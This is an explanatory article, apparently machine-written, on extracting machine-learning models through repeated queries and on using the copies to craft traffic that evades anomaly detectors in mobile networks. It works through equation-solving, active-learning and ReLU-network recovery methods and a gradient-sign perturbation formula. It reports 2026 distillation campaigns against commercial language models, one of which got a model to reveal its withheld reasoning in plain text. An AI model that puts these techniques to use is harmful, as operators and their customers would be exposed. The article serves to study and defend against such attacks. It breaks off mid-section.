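# Model extraction through repeated API queries and its use in attacks on automated network management

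## How models manage networks, and the attack in question

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model without seeing inside it, using only the outputs it returns for the inputs they send. The attacker collects many of these input-output pairs and trains their own model to reproduce them. The original is called the target model, and the copy is called the surrogate model. Some attackers want a valuable product without paying for it. Others study the surrogate in private to find inputs that mislead it, then try those inputs on the target.

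Misleading inputs are a concern in mobile networks because operators are handing more and more decisions to software. *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, a white paper from SNS JU, the European Union's research programme on future networks, lists model extraction, data poisoning and adversarial attacks among the growing threats to network AI.

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "benign" and "malicious" for network traffic. The class it returns is the label, and many classifiers also return scores, which measure how well the input fits each class. An inference interface is the API (application programming interface, a channel for requests and replies between programs) or data channel through which a model takes inputs and returns answers. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, algorithm and training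 data, while one with black-box access sees only its answers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer.

### Closed loops

In a closed loop, software measures the network, decides what to do and does it without human approval. Telemetry is the set of measurements a network reports about itself, such as load, signal quality and errors.

Saving energy at night is a simple example. Suppose two cells, each the area served by one set of antennas, overlap in a suburb. One gives wide coverage and the other adds capacity at busy hours. The base stations report how many phones each cell is serving and how much of its radio capacity is in use. A model uses the recent history to forecast that the capacity cell will carry almost nothing for the next two hours. A control program checks the forecast against the operator's policy, which might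 require the coverage cell to keep some headroom, then moves the few remaining phones to the coverage cell and shuts down the capacity cell's transmitter. The base stations keep reporting, and the program switches the capacity cell back on when load on the coverage cell climbs, but if the forecast was wrong, customers notice before any engineer does.

A bad decision can also spread. In *ZSM Security*, Benzaïd and Taleb (2020) analyze threats to fully automated network management and argue that the main risk of full automation is that it can repeat a small, isolated error quickly and widely.

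### Where the models sit

A mobile network has two main parts, and models run in both. The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the base stations that connect to phones by radio. The core network behind it checks subscribers' identities, sets up their data sessions and carries their traffic to the internet.

Open RAN (O-RAN) is a radio access network built from different vendors' parts, joined by standard open interfaces. An industry body, the O-RAN Alliance, writes the specifications; one recent edition is ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026). The design splits the base station into a radio unit at the mast, plus a distributed unit and a centralised unit that can run as software elsewhere. It also moves control into separate platforms called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), which host control applications as a phone hosts apps. Outside companies can write these applications,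 so a program from one supplier may run beside a model from another.

*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the data that Open RAN produces, describes two such platforms. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, which receive telemetry from the base-station units and send back control decisions over the E2 interface. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, which work with slower, network-wide data and pass policies to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface. Switching off the suburban cell would be a typical job for an rApp. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which run on or near the distributed and centralised units, for decisions needed faster than a RIC can make them.

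In the core, the matching component is the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which collects data from other core functions and supplies them with statistics and predictions. 3GPP's *4.3 Nnwdaf_AnalyticsInfo Service*, part of the 5G standard, includes analytics on network function load, device movement and abnormal behaviour. Most of the example consumers in 3GPP's *7 Nnwdaf Services Description* are other core functions or the operator's own management systems. The list also includes application functions, which can belong to partner companies, and the exposure function, through which the core serves outsiders.

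*Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues) describes a complete loop built around an NWDAF on a testbed with simulated phones. The function that forwards user traffic regularly reported each device's flows to the NWDAF, which used them to draw a graph of which devices were communicating with which. The NWDAF then computed a few features for every device, such as its number of incoming and outgoing links, and a classifier used these to label each device as a bot or not. When the classifier flagged a bot, the function in charge of data sessions ended that device's session. This happened within seconds of the start of the malicious scanning, and most of the delay came from waiting until the classifier had enough traffic to recognise the pattern.

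A consumer of the NWDAF asks for a type of report, for example on abnormal behaviour, and gets back a list of suspect devices. It does not submit feature values of its own choosing. The interface that accepts feature values and returns a classification is internal, between two components of the NWDAF. A partner company's queries would therefore be much less useful for copying the classifier than the queries that most research on model extraction assumes.

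An edge interface is an API served near the users, at base stations, local computing sites or the operator's boundary with partners. Benzaïd and Taleb give the example of a model that uses the physical properties of a radio signal to decide whether a device may use a local computing site.

| Component | Location | Time scale | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| dApp (a research proposal) | On or near the base station's distributed and centralised units | Under 10 milliseconds | Control of a single radio node |
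| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Sharing out radio resources |
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | Over 1 second | Energy saving, long-term tuning, policies for xApps |
| NWDAF | Core network | Seconds, on the testbed of Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues | Load forecasts, detection of abnormal devices |
| Edge interface | Base stations, local computing sites, partner boundary | Depends on the service behind it | Admitting a device to a local service |

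### How far operators had automated by 2026

TM Forum, an industry association, grades network automation from Level 0 (manual operation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). Most operators were at Level 2 or 3 in August 2026, according to *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a guide from the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators. For example, at Level 3 of fault management in the core network, preset rules handle routine cases and people still oversee the major decisions. At Level 4, the software would also handle complex faults within limits set by the operator, and call in people only for exceptions.

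I would use the survey figures only for the general picture, which is that few operators run whole networks without people. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, against 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* compares this with an Accenture study that placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, which is inconsistent with NGMN Alliance's "most at 2 or 3". TM Forum has conceded that its assessment tool is too subjective.

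*Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) points out that TM Forum's definition applies Level 4 to "select scenarios", so the grade describes a task rather than a whole network. An operator at Level 2 or 3 overall may already have some loops that act without human intervention. NGMN Alliance describes closed-loop operation through RICs and rApps as widely available. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, said that its autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a single winter storm in January 2026. However, many existing loops run on fixed rules and contain no trained model to extract.

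The newest layer consists of agents built on large language models, which can interpret an operator's goal, plan steps and call other software to carry them out. Almost a third of respondents in TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* had introduced generative AI into network operations, but most were still planning. *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, August 2026) found that most operators were still piloting agents. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, November 2026) described agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, with the longer-term aim of carrying out those actions without human intervention. According to *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026), the forum has urged operators to limit what agents may do and to verify their actions.

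Older models remain relevant when agents are introduced. NGMN Alliance expects agents to work on top of existing automation, calling rApps and specialised controllers as tools. A small classifier that flags abnormal traffic would then supply labels to both agents and fixed rules, and a wrong label could lead either to a wrong action.

### The scenario and its four premises

*AI for Beyond 5G Networks* (Benzaïd and Taleb, 2022), a survey of how AI can defend mobile networks, be used to attack them, and be attacked itself, describes the attack. An operator protects its radio access network with an anomaly detector, which relies on an online machine-learning service to spot suspicious activity. Among other things, the detector looks for signalling storms, in which many devices send control messages at once and exhaust the base stations' capacity to handle connections. The attacker, who can access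 only the service's inference API, queries it to work out the model's architecture and parameters well enough to build a surrogate model. The attacker then puts the surrogate into the malware of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The malware uses the surrogate to shape the bots' traffic so that the detector labels the storm benign.

This is a scenario, told in a paragraph and a diagram. Benzaïd and Taleb trained no detector for it, counted no queries and sent no traffic. They had run a related experiment in *ZSM Security*, and it shows what the surrogate is for. There they trained a neural network to recognise denial-of-service attacks in a public dataset of network flows, with 99.65% accuracy on flows it had not seen, and then attacked it with full white-box knowledge. The simplest of their three methods computes the perturbation η as

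η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the flow's list of features, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which each feature must move to increase the loss. The formula keeps only the sign of each movement, and ε sets its size. All three methods cut the detector's accuracy by more than 58%, and the most damaging by as much as 86.83%.

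An attacker with black-box access does not know θ, which the formula requires. The attacker does know all of a surrogate's parameters, and can compute η on the surrogate and hope that it works on the target. The experiment did not test whether this works, since it involved no extraction and no surrogate copied from the target. It also altered records in a dataset, not traffic on a network. Two of the methods changed 78% of a flow's features on average, which would be hard to do with real packets; the third changed 14%.

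For the scenario to work against a real operator, four things have to be true:

1. An attacker can copy the target model by querying it.
2. Attacks built on the copy also work on the original.
3. The attacker can get the altered inputs to the model, and the network acts on the result.
4. Access controls are weak enough to allow all this.

Benzaïd and Taleb describe an attacker who uncovers the model's architecture and parameters, which is more than the attack requires. A surrogate built quite differently can work if it places the boundary between benign and malicious traffic in nearly the same place. However, a surrogate can agree with the original on almost all everyday traffic and still be wrong near that boundary, where evasive traffic has to pass.

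Benzaïd and Taleb draw on earlier work on machine learning for the claim that attacks carry over from a copy of a model to the original, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is an empirical tendency, and experiments are needed to determine how strong it is for small models trained on network measurements.

Attacks on networks differ from the early attacks on image classifiers mainly in how the attacker delivers the altered input. Someone attacking an image classifier can often submit the altered picture directly. The network computes the detector's features from traffic, so a botnet has to send traffic that produces features the detector will classify as benign and that still overloads the base stations.

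The requirement that "the network acts on the result" means different things depending on the attacker's aim. To hide a storm, the attacker needs the network to do nothing, so a detector that only raises alarms for human staff would fail in the same way as one inside a closed loop. Automation adds far more to the danger when the aim is to make the network shut down a busy cell, because that attack needs a loop that acts on a false forecast without anyone checking it.

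The attacker needs two separate kinds of access, one to query the model and one to influence what it measures. An ordinary subscriber influences the measurements by using a phone but normally has no inference API to call. An rApp supplier, or a partner with an analytics contract, may have some of both. Tight control of queries blocks the copying but doesn't stop an attacker from influencing the measurements, and one who can observe how the network reacts to their own traffic might try to attack without a copy.

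## What counts as model extraction

Copying a model can mean building a surrogate that does the same job about as well as the target, or one that gives the same answers, including the same mistakes. An attacker who wants to get traffic past a detector needs the second kind, because the attacker has to find traffic that the detector misclassifies.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction by its aim of replicating a target model's functionality. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, includes the method in its definition, with the attacker systematically querying a deployed model and training a surrogate on the replies.

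In symbols, the attacker faces a target f and an interface that returns some part r of its output. They collect the pairs

(x₁, r(f(x₁))), …, (x_B, r(f(x_B)))

where B is the query budget, the number of questions they can put to the target. From these pairs, and from any data of their own, they build a surrogate g without ever seeing f's parameters. They have extracted the model if g reproduces f's behaviour to some standard, and attackers with different aims set different standards.

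### Three goals

A company that wants a rival product without the research costs cares about accuracy, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer:

accuracy(g) = Pr[g(x) = y]

Here x is an input of the kind the model will receive in use, and y is the correct answer for x. This attacker welcomes a surrogate that avoids some of the target's mistakes.

Other attackers want the target's own answers, right or wrong. They care about fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target agree:

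fidelity(g, f) = Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

Attackers can estimate fidelity by giving n fresh inputs to both the target model and their copy, then dividing the number of matching answers by n. They do not need to know the correct answer y, but each test input uses one query to the target.

The strictest goal is an equivalent function, where g(x) = f(x) for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in practice. Recovering the parameters would achieve this, but even perfect knowledge of the function doesn't determine which parameters the model uses, because different sets can produce the same function. For example, renumbering the neurons in one layer of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. "Recovering the parameters" therefore usually means finding one of many equivalent sets.

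An invented example shows how much accuracy and fidelity can differ. A traffic sample contains 1,000 flows, 500 from a botnet and 500 from ordinary users. The target model is out of date. It passes all the ordinary flows but catches only 100 of the botnet's, so it is right on 600. One attacker trains a surrogate on the target's outputs, and the two disagree on 20 flows. The surrogate corrects the target's error on 10 of these and makes a new error on the other 10, so it is also right on 600. A second attacker ignores the target and trains a detector on correctly labelled traffic.

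| Model | Correct answers | Same answer as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 600 | 1,000 |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers | 600 | 980 |
| Independent detector trained on correct labels | 950 | 550 to 650 |

The surrogate has 98% fidelity but only 60% accuracy. It is still more useful than the independent detector to a botnet's owner, who wants to know which malicious flows the target lets through. The surrogate also lets through 390 of the 400 malicious flows that the target misses. The independent detector would flag at least 350 of them, so an owner who relied on it would discard most of the disguises that get past the target.

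The two measures are linked by a simple bound:

|accuracy(g) − accuracy(f)| ≤ 1 − fidelity(g, f)

The accuracies of two models can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. A faithful copy is therefore about as accurate as the original, whether the original is good or bad.

Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. If the target labels 990 of every 1,000 everyday flows benign, a program that labels every flow benign has 99% fidelity but is useless for planning an attack. Even near the decision boundary, where evasive traffic has to pass, matching labels may not be enough. The usual attack methods follow the surrogate's gradient, and two models can assign the same labels to a set of inputs while their gradients point in different directions.

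Many network models return a number instead of a label. Two load forecasts will almost never be identical, so the formula needs a tolerance τ:

fidelity(g, f) = Pr[|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ τ]

The sensible tolerance depends on what the network does with the forecast. If a control program shuts down a cell whenever forecast load falls below 5%, an attacker mainly needs a surrogate whose forecasts fall on the same side of 5% as the target's.

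### What the interface returns

How much an attacker learns from each query depends on r, the part of the output that the interface returns. The examples below use a hypothetical traffic detector with three classes.

| Output | Example | What an attacker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Botnet" | Which side of a boundary the input lies on, and nothing about how close it is |
| Score | "Botnet", 0.93 | Whether a small change to the input moved it towards or away from the boundary, even when the label stays the same |
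| Full probabilities | Botnet 0.93, scanning 0.05, benign 0.02 | Which other classes are close, with several numbers per query for the surrogate to match |
| Explanation | "Mainly the number of outgoing links" | Which features drive the decision; some methods return the gradient itself, which points to the change an attacker should make |
| Timing | A slower reply for some inputs | Hints about the model's size and design, or about the path an input takes through it |

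An attacker who gets only labels has label-only access. With two classes, a label carries at most one bit of information, while a score can carry many more. But honest users have good reasons to want scores and explanations. A program that switches off cells can use a forecast's confidence to decide how much spare capacity to keep, and an engineer can use an explanation to check an alarm.

Timing is a side channel, which means it leaks information through how a system runs rather than through its answers. Zhao and colleagues cite attacks that measure electromagnetic emissions or the timing of a processor's cache, aimed at edge computing and jointly trained models. These attacks often require the attacker to be near the hardware or to run software on it, which is easier at a roadside cabinet than in a guarded data centre.

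### Weight theft, inversion, membership inference and distillation

Someone who steals the file containing a model's weights (its learned parameters) has an exact copy of the model and does not need to train a surrogate. Encrypted storage and tight control of staff accounts help against this theft, but they do little against extraction, because an extraction attacker uses the model's interface much as any customer would.

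Model inversion and membership inference also use a model's answers, but they reveal information about its training data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what the data looked like, such as the typical traffic profile of one class of device. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record, such as a certain company's traffic, was in the training set. Extraction can be a first step toward either attack. Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can use extracted models to infer sensitive data, and they can make as many attempts as they like on a surrogate without the operator noticing.

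Distillation is harder to separate from extraction. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, by choosing the student g that minimises

Σᵢ L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))

where L measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. An operator might do this to squeeze its own anomaly detector into the small computer at a base station. An attacker training a surrogate can minimise exactly the same sum. The difference is that the operator owns the teacher, or has the owner's consent, so the mathematics alone cannot settle whether a given case is an attack.

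### An observer who never sends a query

An application on a RIC may be able to read a shared store that holds another application's input telemetry and decisions. It could then record these inputs and outputs without ever calling the other application's model, and its owner could train a surrogate on the records.

RAND's definition requires systematic querying, so it would exclude this case. Zhao and colleagues' definition includes it and suits networks better, because researchers have copied an xApp this way, and an attacker can search a surrogate for misleading inputs regardless of how they obtained the training pairs. Extraction therefore means using a model's outputs, without access to its parameters, to build a surrogate that reproduces its behaviour, whether or not the attacker chose the inputs.

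An observer needs read access rather than permission to call the model, so limits on the number of calls do not apply. But an observer cannot choose the inputs, while a caller could use every query on flows near the decision boundary. If one flow in 1,000 is abnormal, the observer must record about a million flows to see 1,000 abnormal ones, and flows near the boundary may be rarer still.

Some cases are borderline. On the testbed of Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues, the network ended a device's session when the classifier labelled the device a bot. The device's owner could vary its traffic and infer the label from whether the connection survived. The owner would then have slow, label-only access to the classifier without an inference interface, but would lose a session with each "bot" label.

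### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Companies have collected far more outputs from large language models than any network experiment has collected from its target. It is unclear whether they copied those models in a way that would help someone mislead the originals.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling them without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, so many of them may have looked unremarkable on their own. Anthropic said the pattern of requests revealed them, with variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of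 times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The figures had grown by September, when Anthropic reported five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

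On September 8 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, took up the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and advised American developers on how to detect it and alter answers to suspected distillers.

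OpenAI followed on September 30 with a case that involved hidden outputs. Its reasoning models keep an internal record of how they work through a task, which the interface withholds from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to obtain that record. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the operators carried encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text, without breaking the encryption. They used a flaw that OpenAI has since fixed. OpenAI first noticed the activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The r in the definition should therefore stand for what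 an attacker can get out of an interface, which may be more than its designers meant to return.

All these counts come from the accusers, who either compete with the accused companies or represent a government that competes with them. Anthropic at least named the kinds of evidence behind its attributions, including internet addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI but gave no technical evidence for the link, as Johnson points out.

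Parts of the agencies' account are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek had released R1 that January. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain some of the mismatch.

If the accusations are broadly right, the companies wanted capability. Anthropic says in its post that they targeted coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, and the agencies list models from four American developers among Moonshot AI's sources. A model trained on the outputs of several others cannot match all of them where they differ. Sometimes the distillers seem to have wanted a model that behaved differently from the original. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically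 sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. This extraction aimed for accuracy on chosen tasks, and low fidelity elsewhere did the distillers no harm.

### The dispute over theft

Moonshot AI had already denied copying before the agencies and OpenAI made their accusations. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of stealing American technology to build its Kimi K3 model. A Moonshot AI employee, Randy Xian, replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had gone public only two weeks before K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, said K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports his denial and adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, had conceded that distillation could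 not explain its performance.

The timing argument is sound but limited. Nobody trains a frontier model from scratch in two weeks, but a developer can add a late round of fine-tuning in that time, and the agencies claim that Moonshot AI used "significant" Fable 5 data, not that K3 consists of it. The campaign OpenAI described can't have contributed much to K3 at launch, because it peaked more than a week later.

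None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. But China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), said the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards on the grounds that American companies distil Chinese models too.

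The accusers agree that distillation itself is legitimate, so the dispute is about permission. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to download and build on, and a company does not need false accounts to distil one of those. The ministry's stronger argument is that broad geographic restrictions in the terms of use are unfair conditions that dominant companies impose. If that is right, breaking them is a lesser wrong.

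Calling model extraction "theft" is contentious even outside China. AI experts whom Shen quotes objected that a model's output is not under copyright, and Nvidia described the practice as "competition", according to Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026). But a customer who opens accounts under false names and trains a competing model against the terms of service may have committed fraud or broken a contract, whoever owns the output. A network operator would be in a similar position if a supplier or partner trained a surrogate on the operator's analytics, and would benefit from a contract that forbids such training.

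### What the campaigns imply for network models

The campaigns show that customers can collect a model's outputs in bulk even when its owner forbids it, blocks whole countries and monitors the traffic. They are much weaker evidence of how many queries it would take to copy a network model. The distillers wanted a broad range of skills from some of the largest models in existence. A bot detector like the one on Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues' testbed takes a few features and chooses between two labels, so there is far less to copy. But each reply also contains far less information, perhaps one word where Claude would return several paragraphs of step-by-step reasoning.

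Access also differs. Distillers could hide among a huge number of ordinary customers, and Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. An operator's analytics interface has a short list of known consumers, so a few thousand new ones would be easy to notice. The attacker is therefore more likely to be a supplier or partner who already has an account.

The published counts of accounts, exchanges and tokens measure effort rather than fidelity. Nobody can work out from them how often Qwen or Kimi gives the same answer as Claude, let alone whether an input that misleads one would mislead the other.

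RAND rates model extraction in general as low to moderate in difficulty. It rates control policies, which make decisions over time, as harder to copy but still feasible with imitation learning, in which a model learns from recorded decisions. They are harder partly because each decision changes the telemetry used for the next one. If a surrogate matches 99% of a controller's decisions and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of matching 100 decisions in a row. After the first disagreement, the two may be dealing with networks in different states. Such a surrogate is accurate enough for an attacker who needs to corrupt one decision, but probably not for one who wants to predict an hour of the controller's behaviour.

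## How repeated queries recover a model

An attacker can calculate the parameters of the simplest classifiers directly. Each answer that includes a confidence score gives an equation in which the parameters are the unknowns, and enough equations leave only one solution. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this works well against commercial prediction services. More complicated models take more queries, and for some the attacker can get only a close imitation.

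### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds an intercept and squeezes the total into a probability. For d features x = (x₁, …, x_d), weights w and intercept β,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

An attacker who receives the probability can undo the squeezing by taking its log-odds:

ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] = w·x + β

The right-hand side has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 scored answers determine the whole model as long as no query is redundant. With two features, for example, three queries that lie on one line would not be enough.

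For example, a detector might have two features, with weights 2 and −1, and an intercept of 0.5. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the intercept and sends three queries.

| Query | Answer | Log-odds | Answer rounded to one decimal | Log-odds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | 0.9 | 2.197 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | 0.4 | −0.405 |

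The first log-odds value is the intercept, 0.5. Subtracting it from the second gives one weight, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and subtracting it from the third gives the other, −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

If the interface rounds its answers to one decimal, the same arithmetic gives weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and an intercept of 0.41. All three are clearly wrong, but the decision boundary hardly moves, from x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5 to x₂ = 2.21x₁ + 0.5. If both features range from 0 to 1, the original and recovered models give the same label on 99.4% of possible inputs.

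This is partly luck, because the intercept and the second weight shrank in the same proportion, and a boundary doesn't move when all the parameters do so. Rounding causes larger errors for queries far from the boundary. At (3, 0) the true score is 0.998, which rounds to 1.0, and the log-odds of 1.0 are infinite. An attacker who gets rounded scores therefore does better with inputs that score near 0.5, and can send extra queries to average out the rounding errors.

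Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained on public datasets. Copying the two-class logistic models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on all the test inputs. None of the queries depended on an earlier answer, so an attacker could send them all in one batch.

With more than two classes, each answer contains several probabilities and so gives several equations. These equations have no neat algebraic solution, but a computer can search for the parameters that fit them best. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, 265 queries gave a copy with 99.96% fidelity, and 530 queries gave a copy that matched the model perfectly on the test data.

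The same search works on small neural networks, but less reliably, because it can settle on parameters that fit the collected answers well but differ from the target's. For one network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown parameters, about one query for every two unknowns produced 98.2% fidelity on test data, and five queries per unknown raised it to 99.96%. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter. According to the survey, the attacker must know the model's architecture, but the queries need not be realistic or even meaningful.

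Decision trees need a different method because their output jumps from one value to another. A tree sorts each input down a path of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint called a leaf, and every leaf has its own label and score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to recognise the leaf, then varied one feature at a time to find where the input moved to a different leaf. Extracting a tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries. A tree with 318 leaves took 29,609 queries when the service accepted inputs with missing features, and 101,057 when it did not. The researchers suspected that ensembles, which combine the answers of many models, would be harder to extract, but did not test any.

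Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts, so they did not have to evade monitoring.

### Querying in rounds

An attacker who gets only labels, or who does not know what kind of model is answering, can train a surrogate on the answers and use it to choose better questions. The procedure runs in a loop:

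1. Send a first batch of queries, often random ones.
2. Train a surrogate g on the answers.
3. Find inputs about which the surrogate is least certain. With two classes, these are the inputs where its score is closest to 0.5.
4. Query the target on those inputs, add the answers to the training data, and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the query budget runs out or when new answers stop changing the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues say this kind of refinement reduces the total number of queries.

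The method comes from active learning, in which a developer who has to pay people to label data picks the examples that will improve the model most. In extraction, the attacker uses the target model's outputs as the labels.

An attacker can locate a detector's threshold more precisely by using earlier answers to choose each query. Suppose the detector uses a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and labels a flow malicious whenever that feature exceeds the threshold. After 20 random queries, the gap between the nearest queried values on either side of the threshold is about 0.1 wide on average. If the attacker instead always queries the middle of the remaining gap, each query halves it, and after 20 queries it is less than a millionth wide.

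The advantage shrinks when there are many features, because the boundary is then a surface that the attacker has to trace in every direction. Tramèr and colleagues spread a fixed query budget over several rounds and compared the loop with purely random queries. The loop did clearly better on logistic models and on support vector machines, another common kind of classifier, but gave little benefit on neural networks at the budgets they tried.

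Their results also show how much more an attacker pays when the interface returns only labels.

| Target | Output | Average queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Scores | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, two classes | Labels | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | Scores | 260 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | Labels | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
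| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | Scores | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | Labels | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries needed by 20 to 100. That increase would matter a great deal to a company that charges by the query, but it matters less to an operator whose partner sends a query every second for ordinary business reasons, because that partner would collect 108,200 labels in about 30 hours.

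The loop can also miss parts of the target's boundary, because it selects queries near the boundary that the surrogate has already learned. If the target labels a small pocket of unusual flows benign inside an otherwise malicious region, the surrogate may confidently label those flows malicious, and the loop would then not query them. Including some random queries in every round reduces this risk, although the pocket may be too small to hit by chance. Such a pocket would be especially useful to an attacker who wants to evade the detector.

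### Random, natural and synthetic queries

The main advantage of random queries is that the attacker needs no data to create them. In a large input space, most of them are unlike anything the target would receive in use. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues' copies usually did better on realistic test data than on random inputs. With 1,112 scored queries, the copy of the small neural network agreed with its target on 98.2% of test data but only 94.3% of random inputs. The researchers found a similar gap in their label-only tests, which they explained by noting that real examples tend to lie far from the boundary, where a rough copy is good enough.

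Natural queries are real inputs, such as recorded network flows. Most of them cover cases that the target handles every day, so little of the query budget goes to rare ones.

Synthetic queries are inputs that the attacker creates, often by altering a few real ones. Tramèr and colleagues describe work from the same year in which Papernot and colleagues enlarged a small dataset this way and accepted a surrogate that matched the target on only about 80% of test data. That was enough for their aim of misleading the target.

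Synthetic data can also fill gaps in what the attacker knows. In *Query-Based Model Extraction Attack on GCN*, Syed, Khalil and colleagues (2025) copied a graph convolutional network, which classifies each item in a network partly by its neighbours. Their attacker did not know all the neighbours' features and trained a separate component to generate plausible ones. The copy reached 85% to 90% fidelity. An attacker would be in a similar position against a bot detector that uses a graph of which devices communicate, because they could fully describe their own devices but not everyone else's.

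These results come from different targets and kinds of data, so they can't be used to rank the three approaches. An attacker with some real traffic would probably start with it, then alter it to bring it closer to the model's decision boundary.

### Exact recovery of ReLU networks

Larger neural networks have too many unknowns for a general equation solver, but attackers can exploit the structure of one very common design, which uses rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units is linear within each region of the input space, and its slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds where the slope changes can use those points to recover the weights.

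For a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Suppose the attacker has found an input x exactly on the crease of neuron j, where wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0, and no other neuron switches nearby. They take a small step ε forwards and backwards along feature i and compare the outputs:

f(x + εeᵢ) + f(x − εeᵢ) − 2f(x) = ε · aⱼ · |wⱼᵢ|

Every other neuron changes by equal and opposite amounts in the two steps, so its effect cancels out. Repeating the test for each feature gives the sizes of the neuron's weights, up to a common factor. Steps along two features at once then show whether their weights have the same sign.

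The crease does not show which side the neuron is active on. Because max(0, t) = t + max(0, −t), a neuron and its sign-flipped version differ only by a linear term, which the rest of the network could supply. Researchers therefore first find a neuron's "signature", its weights up to a factor that may be negative, and then find its sign. Once they have recovered the first layer, they can compute its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

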